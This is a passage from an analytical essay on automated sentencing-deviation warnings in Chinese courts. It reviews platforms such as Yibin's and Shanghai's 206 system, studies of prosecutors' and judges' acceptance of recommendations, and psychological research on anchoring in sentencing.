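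Official policy favours these warnings, but that doesn't show that courts use them. Fan quotes a Supreme People's Court document on judges' responsibility that calls for intelligent monitoring of deviation in the process and results of trials. In 2024, Xiao Kai and colleagues were still recommending that similar-case platforms add such warnings, so presumably many platforms had none.

The Yibin and Jiangxi platforms are better documented, but most of their alerts flag cases that a superior should watch, whatever sentence the judge has in mind, and so are not consistency warnings. The platforms still show how an automated message reaches a court leader and what the leader then has to do.

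### Supervision before the software

Under the old system of advance approval, which predated the platforms, front-line Chinese judges decided routine cases alone but reported harder ones to a presiding judge. The presiding judge could take a case to a meeting of the division, which could pass it up to the adjudication committee.

Reforms from 2015 ended advance approval and made judges responsible for their judgments for life. They also required any intervention to be recorded, which gave judges some protection. Papagianneas cites empirical research that found individual judges gained autonomy as a result. Judges had a stronger reason to resist their superiors, and the superiors did not know how a recorded intervention would affect their own appraisals.

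Under the same reform, court leaders had to keep supervising four types of case: group disputes that could affect social stability, difficult cases that significantly affect society, cases that might conflict with an earlier decision of the same court or a higher one, and cases in which someone has reported the judge for misconduct. The third type is the closest to a consistency warning. If the judge's own court had recently given 36 months for a very similar fraud, the 18-month draft might qualify.

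Court leaders then had to leave judges alone while also making sure that judgments were politically and legally acceptable, and these duties were hard to reconcile. Many held back from supervising because it might count as unlawful interference. In Yibin, a city in Sichuan, judges resisted supervision in the name of an independent trial.

Fan reports that appraisal results help decide judges' grades and bonuses, and whether they remain judges. An on-screen warning may therefore worry even a judge who knows it has no legal force.

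### The Yibin and Jiangxi platforms

The Yibin court began with written rules, which in 2017 banned leaders from giving oral instructions and from intervening in cases they had not heard, and in 2018 defined the four types in more detail. It then turned the definitions into lists of features for criminal, civil and administrative cases, and built software that finds matching cases using a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests.

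When the software identifies such a case, it sends the details to a court leader, who must choose a response from a fixed list. Colours show how far the supervision has progressed. The platform can also alert the court one level above, which decides whether to take over the supervision or leave it to the lower court. Each court sets in advance how sensitive a case must be to trigger this alert.

Another function tracks the judge's procedural steps. If a judge misses a deadline, for example, the platform can freeze the case until the judge reports to a leader and the leader releases it. This is much stronger than a reminder, although it concerns procedure rather than sentence length.

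The platform also records the reason for the flag, the measure the leader chose and the outcome, as well as any failure to respond or decision not to supervise. Under the earlier reform, only an intervention left a record, so a leader could stay out of trouble by doing nothing. Yibin's fuller record may prevent leaders from secretly helping a friend, but it also gives them a reason to ask questions about a case they would otherwise have left to the judge. If a court attached deviation warnings to such a platform, the judge in the fraud case might face an inquiry mainly because the head of division did not want to be recorded as having ignored an alert.

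Jiangxi province's high court built a platform with similar alerts for the four types of case. The platform also tracks cases that have gone on too long and cases that a higher court has overturned. When an appeal court reverses a ruling, it automatically notifies the original judge, who can object online, and the appeal judge can reply. If they still disagree, a review committee takes up the case. Systems that only flag deviations seem to give judges no such way to object.

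Judges were slow to use the platform, and some local courts hardly used it. According to Papagianneas, the Jiangxi court admitted in its own report that first-instance judges were reluctant to object and that appeal judges disliked it when they objected. These admissions are more informative than the report's praise for the system, since a court has little reason to invent them. The Yibin and Jiangxi accounts rest on reports court officials wrote about their own projects, so they are good evidence of what the designers intended but much weaker evidence of what happens in practice.

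### Shanghai's 206 system

Shanghai's 206 system, which assists with criminal cases, deals mainly with a different part of the judgment. Fan links it to guidance on the evidence needed for a conviction, automatic extraction of information from evidence, and a library of evidence standards. In *人工智能辅助司法裁判的现实可能与必要限度* (2020), a study of the possibilities and limits of AI in judging, Shuai Yinan writes that systems of this kind guide and supervise the hearing, the procedure and the final decision, and finds that they have trouble with complex and novel cases.

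In the fraud case, software like this might alert the judge that the file lacks a document fraud files normally contain. Such an alert is closer to an error alarm than a consistency warning if the list of required evidence comes from law, but if the list comes from past files, the alert again measures what is usual. Liu Zifan (2022), in *司法人工智能*, uses the 206 system to argue that such tools can interfere with courts' independent exercise of judicial power and may upset the balance of a trial by strengthening the authorities more than the defence.

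### Assistance for judges, supervision for managers

In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that is its main policy on AI. Under article 5, AI may not replace a judge's decision however far the technology advances, and its output is only a reference. Users can choose whether to accept help from an AI system and can stop using it at any time.

These protections are strong for a judge who wants to ignore a list of suggested cases, but they may be weaker against a deviation warning. The opinion puts similar-case suggestions and help with drafting in article 8, on handling cases, but deviation warnings in article 10, on court management, next to the detection of irregular conduct and the prevention of corruption. If a warning goes to the head of division, the head of division is arguably the user. The judge can decline to use a tool, but has no obvious right to stop a superior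 from using it. However, article 5 requires superiors, too, to treat the output as a reference, so a court that punished a judge because of a warning alone would violate the policy.

Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, repeated the main principle in the March 2026 work report to China's legislature, that AI has to remain an aid and only judges can bear judicial responsibility. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) described the statement as a red line.

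Other parts of Zhang's report suggest closer supervision. Court leaders read and checked 14.163 million cases in 2025, when Chinese courts closed 36.2 million trial and enforcement cases. Fan argued in 2024 that this practice was strengthening the old hierarchy. Leaders may still have intervened in only a small number of cases, since they can read a judgment and leave it alone.

The Supreme People's Court is also replacing separate local systems with one national platform. According to an annex to the report, court management will move from supervision after the event to warnings during a case and prevention beforehand. The annex does not specify that the warnings will cover sentences, but managers will be able to collect trial data from the whole country in real time, which would remove one practical obstacle to a national deviation warning.

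The annex presents early results as encouraging. In eight areas that had used the platform for more than six months, including Zhejiang, Sichuan and Tibet, rates of appeal and retrial applications were better than the national average. This doesn't show that the platform was responsible, because the annex doesn't give the same courts' rates before they joined. Even if appeals did fall, judgments may have become more alike without improving.

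### Must judges consult AI in every case?

In July 2022 the South China Morning Post published Chen's *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, which still shapes foreign accounts of Chinese courts. It reported that AI had a role in every verdict and that the system reached the desk of every working judge. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarised the story as saying that the Supreme Court requires judges to follow the system's advice or give written reasons for the case file if they reject it. China Daily wrote, more mildly, that judges consult AI in "virtually all cases".

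The story drew on a 2022 journal paper by Xu Jianfeng and colleagues, *我国智慧法院体系工程的模式框架和创新实践*. Xu was director of the Supreme People's Court's information centre. The abstract covers how to design and connect a very large set of information systems, and it mentions no duty to consult AI or to explain a refusal.

The court's own rules don't support the claim as a national requirement. The search rules in force in July 2022 required a similar-case search in only four situations, and the required report was a record of the search, not a justification for disagreeing with a machine. Judges could also search by keyword in an ordinary database. Five months after the story, the 2022 opinion gave users an express right to decline AI assistance. That opinion doesn't establish what judges had to do before it was issued, but it is incompatible with a general duty to consult AI now.

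Several real practices could have produced the claim. Most courts had software that suggested similar cases, and judges had to file search reports in some cases. If CGTN is right, at least one system also required an explanation for a deviation. Local courts could impose stricter rules, as Beijing did for searches in civil cases. But judges don't have to use a system just because it is connected to all their computers, and a judge who explains an unusual sentence is not necessarily explaining why the AI was wrong.

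### Fairness, efficiency or control

Chinese officials defend smart courts as a way to make justice faster and more equal. According to Chen's report, Xu's paper credited AI with cutting judges' average workload by more than a third and saving citizens 1.7 billion working hours between 2019 and 2021. These figures come from the people who built the system and cover the whole programme, most of which has nothing to do with deviation warnings. Saving time on typing and filing does not justify alerting a judge's superior to an unusual sentence.

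In *Smart courts, smart justice?*, Papagianneas (2024) reviewed 55 Chinese articles on smart courts, most of them from 2018 and 2019, and found broad agreement among legal scholars that the technology speeds up trials. They were more divided on consistency. Some thought that standard outcomes would make judgments predictable and fair, while others feared that software would enforce uniformity mechanically and take away the discretion that justice depends on. Only six of the 55 articles used a case study, a survey or court visits, so much of the debate was about principles.

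Papagianneas argues that hierarchical control is one of the purposes of the reform. Chinese courts have to decide ordinary disputes by law, but the party-state also wants to be able to intervene when it sees its interests at stake. A platform that separates routine cases from sensitive ones serves both aims, because judges keep their independence in most cases and leaders find out quickly about the sensitive ones. Papagianneas compares the result to an iron cage, because judges can work only through a system that limits their options and records their choices.

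The Yibin platform's stated purpose was supervision, which supports this reading. But the platform also constrains court leaders. An official who once gave instructions orally now has to choose a measure on a screen and leave a record, which could protect judges from improper pressure. That protection depends on leaders no longer giving instructions in private. Research that Papagianneas cites found that leaders in the courts studied avoided recording their interventions.

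The designers' aims may also matter less than they seem to. A separate Jiangxi tool, the "Judge e-Assistant", was supposed to relieve overworked judges, and its developers contrasted it with systems built for supervision. It sorts files, drafts documents and suggests similar cases, but it also records the judge's decisions at every stage, and managers can use those records. Papagianneas concludes that this tool and the Yibin platform had nearly opposite aims but much the same outcome, with more control and less room for discretion.

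Rachel Stern, Benjamin Liebman, Margaret Roberts and Alice Wang (2021) point out in *Automating Fairness?* that the data behind Chinese court software are incomplete and the algorithms often untested, and they warn of diminished judicial authority. The argument from control, by contrast, tends to assume that the tools work. If they work badly, a court leader may receive alerts about sound judgments and none about corrupt ones, and still feel well informed. The judge in the fraud case would then have to defend a correct sentence against a poor comparison.

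Judges may find it hard to show that the comparison is poor. A University of Cologne series on smart courts criticises the algorithms as black boxes that companies protect as trade secrets. In *科技企业参与人工智能司法应用及其规制*, a study of technology companies in the courts, Zheng Xi (2025) argues that these companies not only supply and maintain software but also process court data, control parts of the procedure and in effect take part in judging. A company that chooses the reference group and the threshold has some influence over which sentences a judge must defend, but it bears no responsibility for those sentences.

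Fan sees a similar problem inside the court, where closer monitoring appears to make judges more accountable but can also weaken their motive to work out what the law requires in the case before them. A judge can satisfy the monitoring system by staying close to earlier judgments, even if the reasons behind those judgments don't apply. Fan accepts that courts should treat similar cases alike when the same legal principle covers them. In the fraud case, the judge should therefore ask why earlier defendants received 36 months, and whether those reasons still hold for a man who had already repaid his victims.

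## What studies of Chinese judges and prosecutors have found

Yibin's platform and others like it show how a warning can reach a judge and the judge's superiors, but not how the judge responds. Researchers have looked for evidence of that response in interviews, prosecution records, published judgments and experiments. Only the interviews deal directly with deviation warnings. The other evidence concerns similar influences, such as a prosecutor's recommendation or another court's ruling, so its relevance depends on how closely those influences resemble a warning.

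### What judges report about the alerts

Luo combined fieldwork in Chinese courts with document analysis. In Luo's account, an alert appears when a draft judgment diverges from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines, and the judge must justify the difference to court leaders before going further. CGTN had reported that judges must explain themselves, and The Diplomat had reported that a message goes to their superiors. Luo describes both, as well as the hold on the judgment.

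In the fraud case, a judge who wants to impose 18 months would have to persuade the head of division that early repayment matters, but could impose 36 months without persuading anyone. Luo calls this a presumption against independent reasoning and concludes that the alerts discourage nuance. Internal court authorities, rather than the law, often define which cases count as similar, so the judge may also have to argue against a comparison that the same superiors approved.

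Luo also found that judges start from the outcome the software recommends and then look for precedents to support it. A judgment written this way would cite similar cases and give plausible reasons, so a reader could not tell it from one reasoned from the facts. This is a problem for any study that relies on published judgments.

In the fieldwork, judges in one Jiangsu court used the phrase "multiple-choice justice" to describe a platform that drafts whole judgments from templates and leaves them little room to add their own views. Unlike a consistency warning, such a platform influences the judge before there is any draft to compare with past cases. A provincial high court's description of the change, from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person", is more relevant to warnings, though it comes from the institution that does the watching.

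Luo doesn't give the number of interviews, name the courts or explain how the judges were recruited. Even a few interviews can show that some courts demand a justification and that some judges feel constrained by this, but not how common this is or how often judges give way. A judge may resent an alert and write the explanation without changing the sentence. Any bias could run in either direction, because judges who dislike the software may be keener to talk about it, while cautious ones may prefer not to criticise their court.

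### Visible judges and invisible supervisors

Fan gives a reason to expect that alerts affect even judges who never receive one. He or she draws on Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison design in which a guard in a central tower can see into every cell but the prisoners can't see the guard. The philosopher Michel Foucault argued that people in the prisoners' position begin to police themselves because they know someone could be watching at any moment.

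When courts worked on paper, a superior learned about a case mainly from finished documents, such as a report or a draft judgment. On a shared platform, the superior can open the case at any stage and see what the judge has done and how far that deviates from a preset standard. The judge can't see whether anyone has looked. Fan describes a supervision system in Shanghai with 23 warning points for direct comparisons, and one in the city of Taizhou with 60 risk indicators and alerts in red, yellow and blue. Fan doesn't say how many of these concern the outcome of a case rather than its procedure.

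Some platforms practise what Chinese writers call silent management, in which the system stays in the background as long as the judge's conduct matches the preset standards. Fan points out that supervision continues while the system is silent, and that courts want judges to know this. Because appraisal rewards measurable results, a judge who cares mainly about the appraisal does best by exercising less discretion, which saves time, avoids liability and closes more cases.

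Fan supports this argument with policy documents, descriptions of court systems and legal theory, not with interviews or data on decisions, so it is a hypothesis about behaviour. It is plausible, because court leaders read and check so many cases that a judge has good reason to think somebody may look at theirs. But the software isn't the only source of pressure. *Designing Human-AI System for Legal Research* (2025) explains that Chinese courts evaluate lower-court judges partly by how often higher courts amend or reverse their decisions, which already gives them a strong incentive to follow precedents. Some of the conformity that Fan attributes to digital supervision would presumably exist without it.

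If Fan is right, comparing warned and unwarned judges in the same court would underestimate the effect of the warnings, since the unwarned judges also know about the system and may have adjusted their drafts to avoid a warning.

### Shanghai's higher acceptance rate

The best-known figures on AI and sentencing decisions in China come from the 206 system. Besides checking evidence, it recommends similar cases and suggests a sentence, using more than 50 variables that range from the suspect's employment history to whether the victim has forgiven the accused. Wu and Lin, in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, report results from the records of Shanghai's procuratorate, the city's prosecution service. (This is Wu Wanqiang, not the Wu Yuhao who scored Beijing's judges.)

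Cases that prosecutors handled with AI took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support and 65.6% of those made without it. Wu and Lin think that the data suggest real improvements and that the system appears to make sentencing more consistent.

The software may be good at predicting judges. Suppose a judge would give 24 months whatever the prosecutor recommended. The judge rejects the recommendation if a prosecutor working alone recommends 30 months, but accepts it if the software leads the prosecutor to recommend 24. The acceptance rate rises and the court avoids a disagreement, but the defendant's sentence is the same.

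Conformity would produce the same record. Suppose the judge thinks 18 months is right, but the prosecutor, following the software, recommends 24. The judge knows or guesses that the figure reflects many past cases, and accepts it. The 206 system also assists judges, so both officials may be looking at the same number, and their agreement then wouldn't independently confirm it. The acceptance rate shows how often judges agreed with prosecutors, but assessing judges' independence requires knowing what sentences they would have chosen alone.

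A difference in the cases could also produce the whole gap without any effect of the software. Suppose judges accept 80% of recommendations in simple cases and 50% in difficult ones, with or without AI. If 86% of the AI-assisted cases are simple, but only 52% of the others, then:

with AI: 0.86 × 80% + 0.14 × 50% = 75.8%

without AI: 0.52 × 80% + 0.48 × 50% = 65.6%

These shares are invented, but prosecutors could easily have used a similar-case tool more often for routine thefts, where similar cases are plentiful. Routine cases also finish sooner, so the same selection could account for part of the 23%. But if prosecutors used the software mainly when they were unsure, its real effect on acceptance would be larger than 10 points. Wu and Lin's essay, which summarises their longer article *Access to technology, access to justice*, gives neither the number of cases nor the reason prosecutors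 used AI in only some of them.

Wu and Lin's fieldwork provides more direct evidence of pressure, although on prosecutors rather than judges. It found that once prosecutors have seen the software's recommended figure, they have great difficulty departing from it, even when the details of the case might justify a different sentence. They sometimes give the figure more authority than it deserves. Judges accept about three-quarters of prosecutors' recommendations, so the software's figure can become the sentence without the judge consulting the software. A consistency warning would not catch this, because a sentence based on similar cases will usually be close to the typical outcome.

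Wu and Lin also found that when a sentence turns out to be wrong, the system lets officials blame the algorithm, its developer, or whichever colleague relied on it. Formally, only judges bear judicial responsibility, a principle that Caixin called a red line. But a judge who gave the usual sentence still has an easier defence than one who ignored a warning.

Defence lawyers have no access to the system and often don't know that prosecutors are using it. Prosecutors may show its prediction to a defendant when they negotiate a guilty plea. For example, they might show a range of three to five years and offer the lower end in return for an admission. According to Wu and Lin, 87% of Chinese criminal cases now go through the plea leniency procedure, in which a defendant admits guilt and accepts punishment in return for a lighter sentence. In the fraud case, the defence lawyer is most likely to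 point out that the men who received 36 months had repaid nobody, but a lawyer who doesn't know about the comparison can't do this, and the judge has to find the flaw alone.

Wu and Lin propose, among other safeguards, requiring judges to form an initial opinion before they consult the AI. Judges already write a first draft before they receive a consistency warning, so this safeguard would not protect the second draft they write afterward.

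### Exact recommendations in drunk-driving cases

Lin has also studied whether judges follow prosecutors because they are legally expected to. Under the Criminal Procedure Law of 2018, a court should generally adopt the prosecutor's recommendation when the defendant has admitted guilt and accepted punishment. Guidance from 2019 added that prosecutors should generally recommend an exact sentence. Many Chinese scholars concluded that prosecutors now dominate sentencing. Lin and Li, in *Bindingness or Determinacy* (2026), tested this view on 32,916 judgments in drunk-driving cases.

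Lin and Li found that judges accepted sentencing recommendations at an extremely high rate both before and after 2018, and concluded that the new legal duty was not the cause. They also compared recommendations by how precise they were, controlling for other differences between the cases, partly by matching cases with similar characteristics. Recommending a range affected judges' sentences differently from making a general recommendation, and recommending an exact sentence had a different effect from recommending a range. They interpret these results to mean that prosecutors and judges have gradually reached a consensus on this offence, and that an exact figure then works as an anchor and leaves the judge less room.

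The result about the legal duty is weaker than it looks, because if judges were already accepting nearly every recommendation, a new duty to accept them could hardly have raised the rate. The same duty might have a large effect in cases involving offences where judges often disagree with prosecutors.

Precision could also be partly a sign of an easy case, since prosecutors can most confidently name an exact sentence when the facts leave little doubt about what the judge will do. Matching removes differences recorded in the judgments, such as the driver's blood alcohol level, but not unrecorded ones. And if the two sides really have reached a consensus, some judges who seem to follow the recommendation would have chosen the same sentence anyway.

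Still, the study uses far more decisions than any of the fieldwork, and it separates legal force from numerical precision, two features that a warning system also combines. A court can give a warning no legal force and still display a figure of exactly 36 months. Wang Yijue worries that technology meant to assist with sentencing could come to dominate it, and Lin and Li's results suggest that this could happen even if judges had no duty to obey. A range of 24 to 48 months might put less pressure on the judge than a single number, though nobody has tested this with warnings in a Chinese court.

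Judges in Shanghai rejected between a quarter and a third of recommendations, while rejections were rare in the drunk-driving sample. The two studies may define acceptance differently, but the contrast suggests that acceptance depends heavily on the type of case. If so, a different mix of cases could easily produce a gap of 10 points.

### Does a ruling from another court sway a judge?

An experiment avoids the problem of case selection because the researchers decide who receives the information. For *The Foundations of Judicial Diffusion in China*, Chen and Li (2018) recruited judges from 19 courts in ten regions in the summer of 2015 and received 407 completed surveys out of 488 sent.

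The judges all read the same invented case. A woman had lived for three months with a boyfriend who often assaulted her, and she stabbed him to death while he slept. A provision in a Supreme People's Court opinion allows, but doesn't require, a lighter sentence when a victim of "long-term" domestic abuse kills the abuser. The judges had to decide whether the provision applied and what sentence to give. About half, chosen at random, also read that a court in Henan province had recently given a lenient sentence in a similar case, in which the couple had lived together for two months. The Henan court was a sister court with no authority over the judges in the survey.

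| | Provision applies | Provision doesn't apply | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told about the Henan ruling (203 judges) | 161 | 32 | 10 |
| Not told (204 judges) | 145 | 51 | 8 |

Among the judges who answered, 83% of those who knew about the ruling thought the provision applied, against 74% of those who didn't. If the ruling only moved judges toward applying the provision, it changed the answers of roughly a third of those who would otherwise have said no. A difference this large would arise less than 3% of the time if the ruling had no effect (*p* = 0.026). But the result is not especially robust. If the 18 judges who gave no answer are counted as not having applied the provision, the figures become 79% and 71%, and a standard chi-squared test gives a *p*-value of about 0.055, just above the conventional limit of 0.05.

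The ruling had no detectable effect on sentence length, even though judges who thought leniency was legally justified gave shorter sentences. Chen and Li suggest that some judges accepted the interpretation but didn't feel enough sympathy for the defendant to use their discretion in her favour. They also consider anchoring. The Henan case mentioned a period in months, which may have affected what the judges considered "long-term" but not the sentence, which they expressed in years.

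The effect on sentences may simply have been too small to detect. If applying the provision takes two years off a sentence, and the ruling leads 9% of judges to apply it, the average sentence falls by only 0.09 × 24 ≈ 2 months. The law allows anything from three years to the death penalty for intentional killing, so a survey of 407 judges could easily miss a two-month difference. The lack of a measurable effect therefore doesn't show that other courts' decisions have no influence on judges' sentences.

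Chen and Li gave the same case to law students and received 385 responses. The ruling had much the same effect on them as on the judges, which suggests that neither the role of a judge nor the pressures of working in a court explains the result. However, judges who had not passed the bar examination did not respond to the ruling. A judge whom Chen and Li later contacted thought such colleagues firmly believe that past cases have no place in interpreting a statute.

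The judges answered anonymously, in their own offices, and returned the forms in sealed envelopes. No superior saw the answers, and they didn't affect appraisals. The experiment therefore comes close to isolating the effect of a past decision on a judge's opinion when the judge faces no penalty for departing from it. A single non-binding ruling had a moderate effect, and the typical outcome of thousands of cases might have a larger one, because it is better evidence of what other judges think. The experiment can't measure what happens when the head of division also receives the message. It also can't show whether the ruling improved the judges' decisions, because the meaning of "long-term" is in dispute.

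*Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process* (2023) describes an experiment that comes closer to similar-case search. Law students tended to choose harsher sentences after seeing reference cases with harsher sentences, while lighter reference cases had no significant effect. If judges reacted the same way, warnings would raise lenient sentences more than they reduced harsh ones, and the average sentence would increase even if the software flagged both kinds equally. That would be an important side effect, but the evidence for it is weak, because a significant result in one direction and a non-significant one in the other doesn't prove that the two effects differ, and most of the students had no practical experience of sentencing.

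### The comparison that is missing

No published study appears to have compared Chinese judges' decisions before and after a court introduced deviation warnings, or with and without them. Courts have published before-and-after figures on speed. The South China Morning Post reported that judges in Shenzhen, whose court built its own AI system in 2024, handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 (about 50%) more than the year before. This figure does not measure whether the judgments became more alike or better.

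Research on American sentencing guidelines shows that such a comparison is possible. Edwards, Rushin and Colquitt (2019), in *The Effects of Voluntary and Presumptive Sentencing Guidelines*, found that introducing guidelines in US states can contribute to shorter sentences, smaller differences between judges and smaller racial disparities. The finding covers both voluntary guidelines and presumptive ones, which judges should normally follow. But guidelines are general rules, while a warning flags one judge's decision, so the finding doesn't automatically apply to warnings.

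Chinese courts could make a similar comparison when they introduce warnings at different times. Researchers would measure the change in courts that start using them and subtract the change over the same period in courts that have not yet started:

effect = (after − before, courts with warnings) − (after − before, courts without)

If departures fell from 20% to 12% of cases in courts with warnings, and from 20% to 17% in the others, the estimated effect of the warnings would be 5 percentage points, because 3 points of the 8-point fall would probably have happened anyway. Comparing whole courts also captures judges who change their drafts in advance, as Fan's argument predicts. Starting dates should be assigned at random, because if courts chose their own, those with the most erratic sentencing or the keenest managers might start first.

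Researchers could measure the share of the variation in sentences that depends on the judge, as Wu Yuhao did in Beijing. If that share fell from 8% to 4% for theft, it would be good evidence that the warnings had made judges more consistent. To find out whether the changes also improved the sentences, researchers would need the drafts from before the warnings and an outside standard for comparison. Experienced judges from elsewhere could supply that standard by deciding a sample of the cases from the full file, without knowing the typical outcome, the draft or the final sentence.

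A second experiment could test why judges change their drafts. The software would flag every draft that crosses the threshold and randomly assign it to one of four groups: no warning, a notice without a figure, the figure of 36 months, or the figure plus a message to the head of division. Comparing the second and third groups would show the effect of the figure, and comparing the third and fourth would show the effect of notifying the superior. If judges revise 10% of flagged drafts without a warning and 20% with one, about 200 drafts in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Measuring whether the revisions were right would take more cases, because only the revised drafts provide evidence on that question.

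As long as nobody knows whether the warnings make sentences more accurate, withholding them at random does not clearly leave either group of defendants worse off, though it may seem unfair to those whose cases get no warnings. A court that still objected could run the software with the warnings hidden for a few months before switching them on, recording which drafts it would have flagged and what the judges did with those drafts. Many court platforms already log each step of a case, so the main obstacle is probably access to the records rather than the cost of collecting them.

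## How a typical figure pulls a judgment towards it

A judge in a Chinese court who sees the figure of 36 months is also under other pressures, such as the need to explain an unusual sentence to a superior. Psychologists have studied the effect of a number on its own since the 1970s. Their experiments leave out the superior and the appraisal, so they don't closely resemble a court, but they are a good way to test whether a figure on a screen is enough to change a sentence.

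### Numbers that carry no information

In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people spin a wheel of fortune that was rigged to stop at 10 or 65. The participants first said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations, and then estimated the percentage. Those who saw 10 answered 25% and those who saw 65 answered 45%, according to *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025). The 55-point difference between the wheel's numbers therefore moved the estimates by 20 points, or about 36% of that difference.

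Most of those people presumably knew little about the United Nations, but a random number can also sway judges, who have a case file, a criminal code and years of practice to guide them. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) tested judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience. The participants read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, with a clear statement that the number was random and reflected no legal expertise. They marked the demand as too low, too high or just right, and set a sentence. Those who had seen nine months gave longer sentences than those who had seen three.

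Perhaps they didn't believe the number was random. In another experiment, junior lawyers produced the demand themselves by throwing dice, which the researchers had loaded to give three or nine. Although 79% of them said the number was irrelevant to their sentence, the group still gave longer sentences when the dice gave nine.

*Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reviews this research and describes experiments in which the arbitrary number came from a more realistic source. In one, a journalist asked judges whether the sentence would be higher or lower than a given figure, either one year or three. In another, a spectator in the courtroom shouted either for five years in jail or for the defendant's release. Both the question and the shout influenced the sentences. Experienced judges were as susceptible as junior lawyers, but they felt much more certain of their decisions. A judge's confidence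 that a warning didn't affect a decision is therefore weak evidence that it had no effect.

In many of these experiments, participants had to compare the number with the right sentence before setting one. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021) point out in *Combined Anchoring* that judges don't have to do this in real trials, and that the effect can disappear when experimenters leave the comparison out. But a consistency warning makes the comparison for the judge, since its message is that 18 months is far below 36. A judge who then has to write an explanation can hardly avoid thinking about the gap.

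Imhoff and Nickolaus ran an experiment without the comparison question, using an analysis fixed in advance. They gave 475 German law students a manslaughter file in which a man had hit his partner's lover over the head with a bottle. The prosecution demanded a sentence of 105 or 153 months, and the defence 27 or 75. Both sides' demands influenced the students' sentences, and their order made no difference. The results best fitted the idea that each demand influenced different people. If warnings work the same way, a modest average shift could hide the fact that some judges adopt the typical figure outright while others ignore it.

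### How large the effect is in legal decisions

*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants. It measured the effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. In studies with a control group, *d* was 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.73). In studies without one, it was 0.91 (0.69 to 1.12). If different judges' sentences for the same case had a standard deviation of 6 months, these effects would amount to about 3.5 and 5.5 months. The effect is larger in studies without a control group at least partly because they compare people who saw a high number with people who saw a low one, and the two groups' answers shift in opposite directions.

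The true effects may be smaller, because Bystranowski and colleagues found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. Something similar may have happened in economics. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020), a review of 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for a good, describes strong early results followed by weaker and less consistent ones. However, Imhoff and Nickolaus cite a large replication project in which anchoring effects were two to three times as large as in the original studies. Anchoring almost certainly exists, but its size in any given setting is much less certain.

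It is also unclear what makes the effect stronger or weaker. Most of the moderators that Bystranowski and colleagues tested had no significant influence, though the results suggested that legal expertise, the size of the number and its relevance to the case may matter. Effects were somewhat weaker in criminal cases than in civil ones. An absurdly high demand still pulled decisions upwards, but less than a merely high one did.

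*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* describes an experiment with 1,968 people that varied the conditions under which anchoring occurs. Mental load and more extreme numbers both increased the effect. These results are a concern for consistency warnings, because the judges who receive them are busy and the threshold means that a warning appears only when the typical figure is far from the draft.

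A warning that reads "3 years" could even have a different effect from one that reads "36 months". In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie studied more than 600 trial judges in three countries and found that judges imposed shorter sentences when they worked in months rather than in years.

### The Japanese sentencing histogram

Experiments with dice show that even an uninformative number can move a sentence. Because a typical figure does carry information, the most relevant experiments are those in which people see real or realistic sentencing data.

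Japan is a natural place to study this effect. Since 2009, members of the public have sat with professional judges in serious criminal cases and helped decide both guilt and the sentence. Saeki and Watamura (2014), in *The Impact of Sentencing Decisions about Similar Cases and Others' Opinion*, explain that these lay judges look at graphs of the sentences in similar past cases. Their later chapter, *The Impact of Previous Sentencing Trends on Lay Judges' Sentencing Decisions* (2018), cites a newspaper report in which senior court officials described such material as only for reference. Chinese policy likewise treats AI output as only for reference.

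*Experimental verification of the anchoring effect of a punishment reference histogram* (Watamura, Wakebe and Saeki, 2014) tested whether people choose different prison terms after seeing a histogram, a bar chart of how many past sentences fell into each range. Eighty undergraduates listened to a murder trial and chose a prison term. About half saw a histogram with a peak at 5 to 10 years, which the researchers chose because it was short for so serious a crime. The others saw a histogram with no peak. The students who saw the peak chose significantly shorter terms.

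That result alone doesn't show a bias. The peak indicated that most courts had given between 5 and 10 years in similar cases, while the histogram without a peak suggested that courts disagreed. Students who had never sentenced anybody had good reason to move towards the peak and much less reason to move towards any one point on the other graph. The low peak was still a useful choice, because the seriousness of the crime should have pushed the students towards longer sentences.

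A further experiment in the paper comes closer to separating the effect of the information from that of its presentation by comparing the histogram with a table of the same data. The peak in the histogram influenced sentences more strongly than the table did, which suggests that people were not responding only to the information. A histogram of the same shape that showed different data did not have this effect. Watamura and colleagues conclude that the most likely cause is the visual attraction of the peak.

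The comparison with the table supports them, but a table takes more work to read than a histogram, and a student who never worked out where most of the sentences lay could not use that fact. The histogram may then have led people to use information they would otherwise have neglected, rather than to rely on it too much. To tell which happened, we would need an independent standard for the right sentence, which a mock murder trial doesn't provide.

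A purely visual pull does not easily explain the result for the histogram with different data, since its shape was identical. The participants seem to have considered what the graph was about, unlike the lawyers who followed numbers from their own dice. This difference may have arisen because the lawyers had to mark the random number as too high or too low, which made them apply it to the case. It may also be due to chance, because failing to find an effect in a student experiment is weaker evidence than finding one.

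*A review of psychological studies on the saiban-in system conducted in Japan* (Fujita, 2020) covers 193 publications on the lay judge system and lists the sentencing graph, the defendant's nationality and previous convictions among the influences on lay sentences. It also describes an experiment in which people gave heavier sentences and became more confident after hearing someone else's opinion about the sentence. It made no difference whether the opinion came from a professional judge or another lay judge, so deference to expertise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

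The histogram differs from a consistency warning in several ways. The students saw it before they had chosen a sentence, and it showed a range of years instead of one figure. They were also beginners and were not accountable to anyone. It is hard to say whether a warning would have a stronger or weaker pull, but the experiment is still relevant to how to design one.

A warning that displays only "36 months" shows the most common sentence but not how widely sentences vary. They varied widely in Bai's traffic cases, and a judge who could see this would know that much shorter sentences were sometimes given. Showing the whole distribution would provide that information, but the Japanese results suggest that a graph of it would still draw the judge to the middle, and that a table might do so less. Some judges may not bother to read a table, however.

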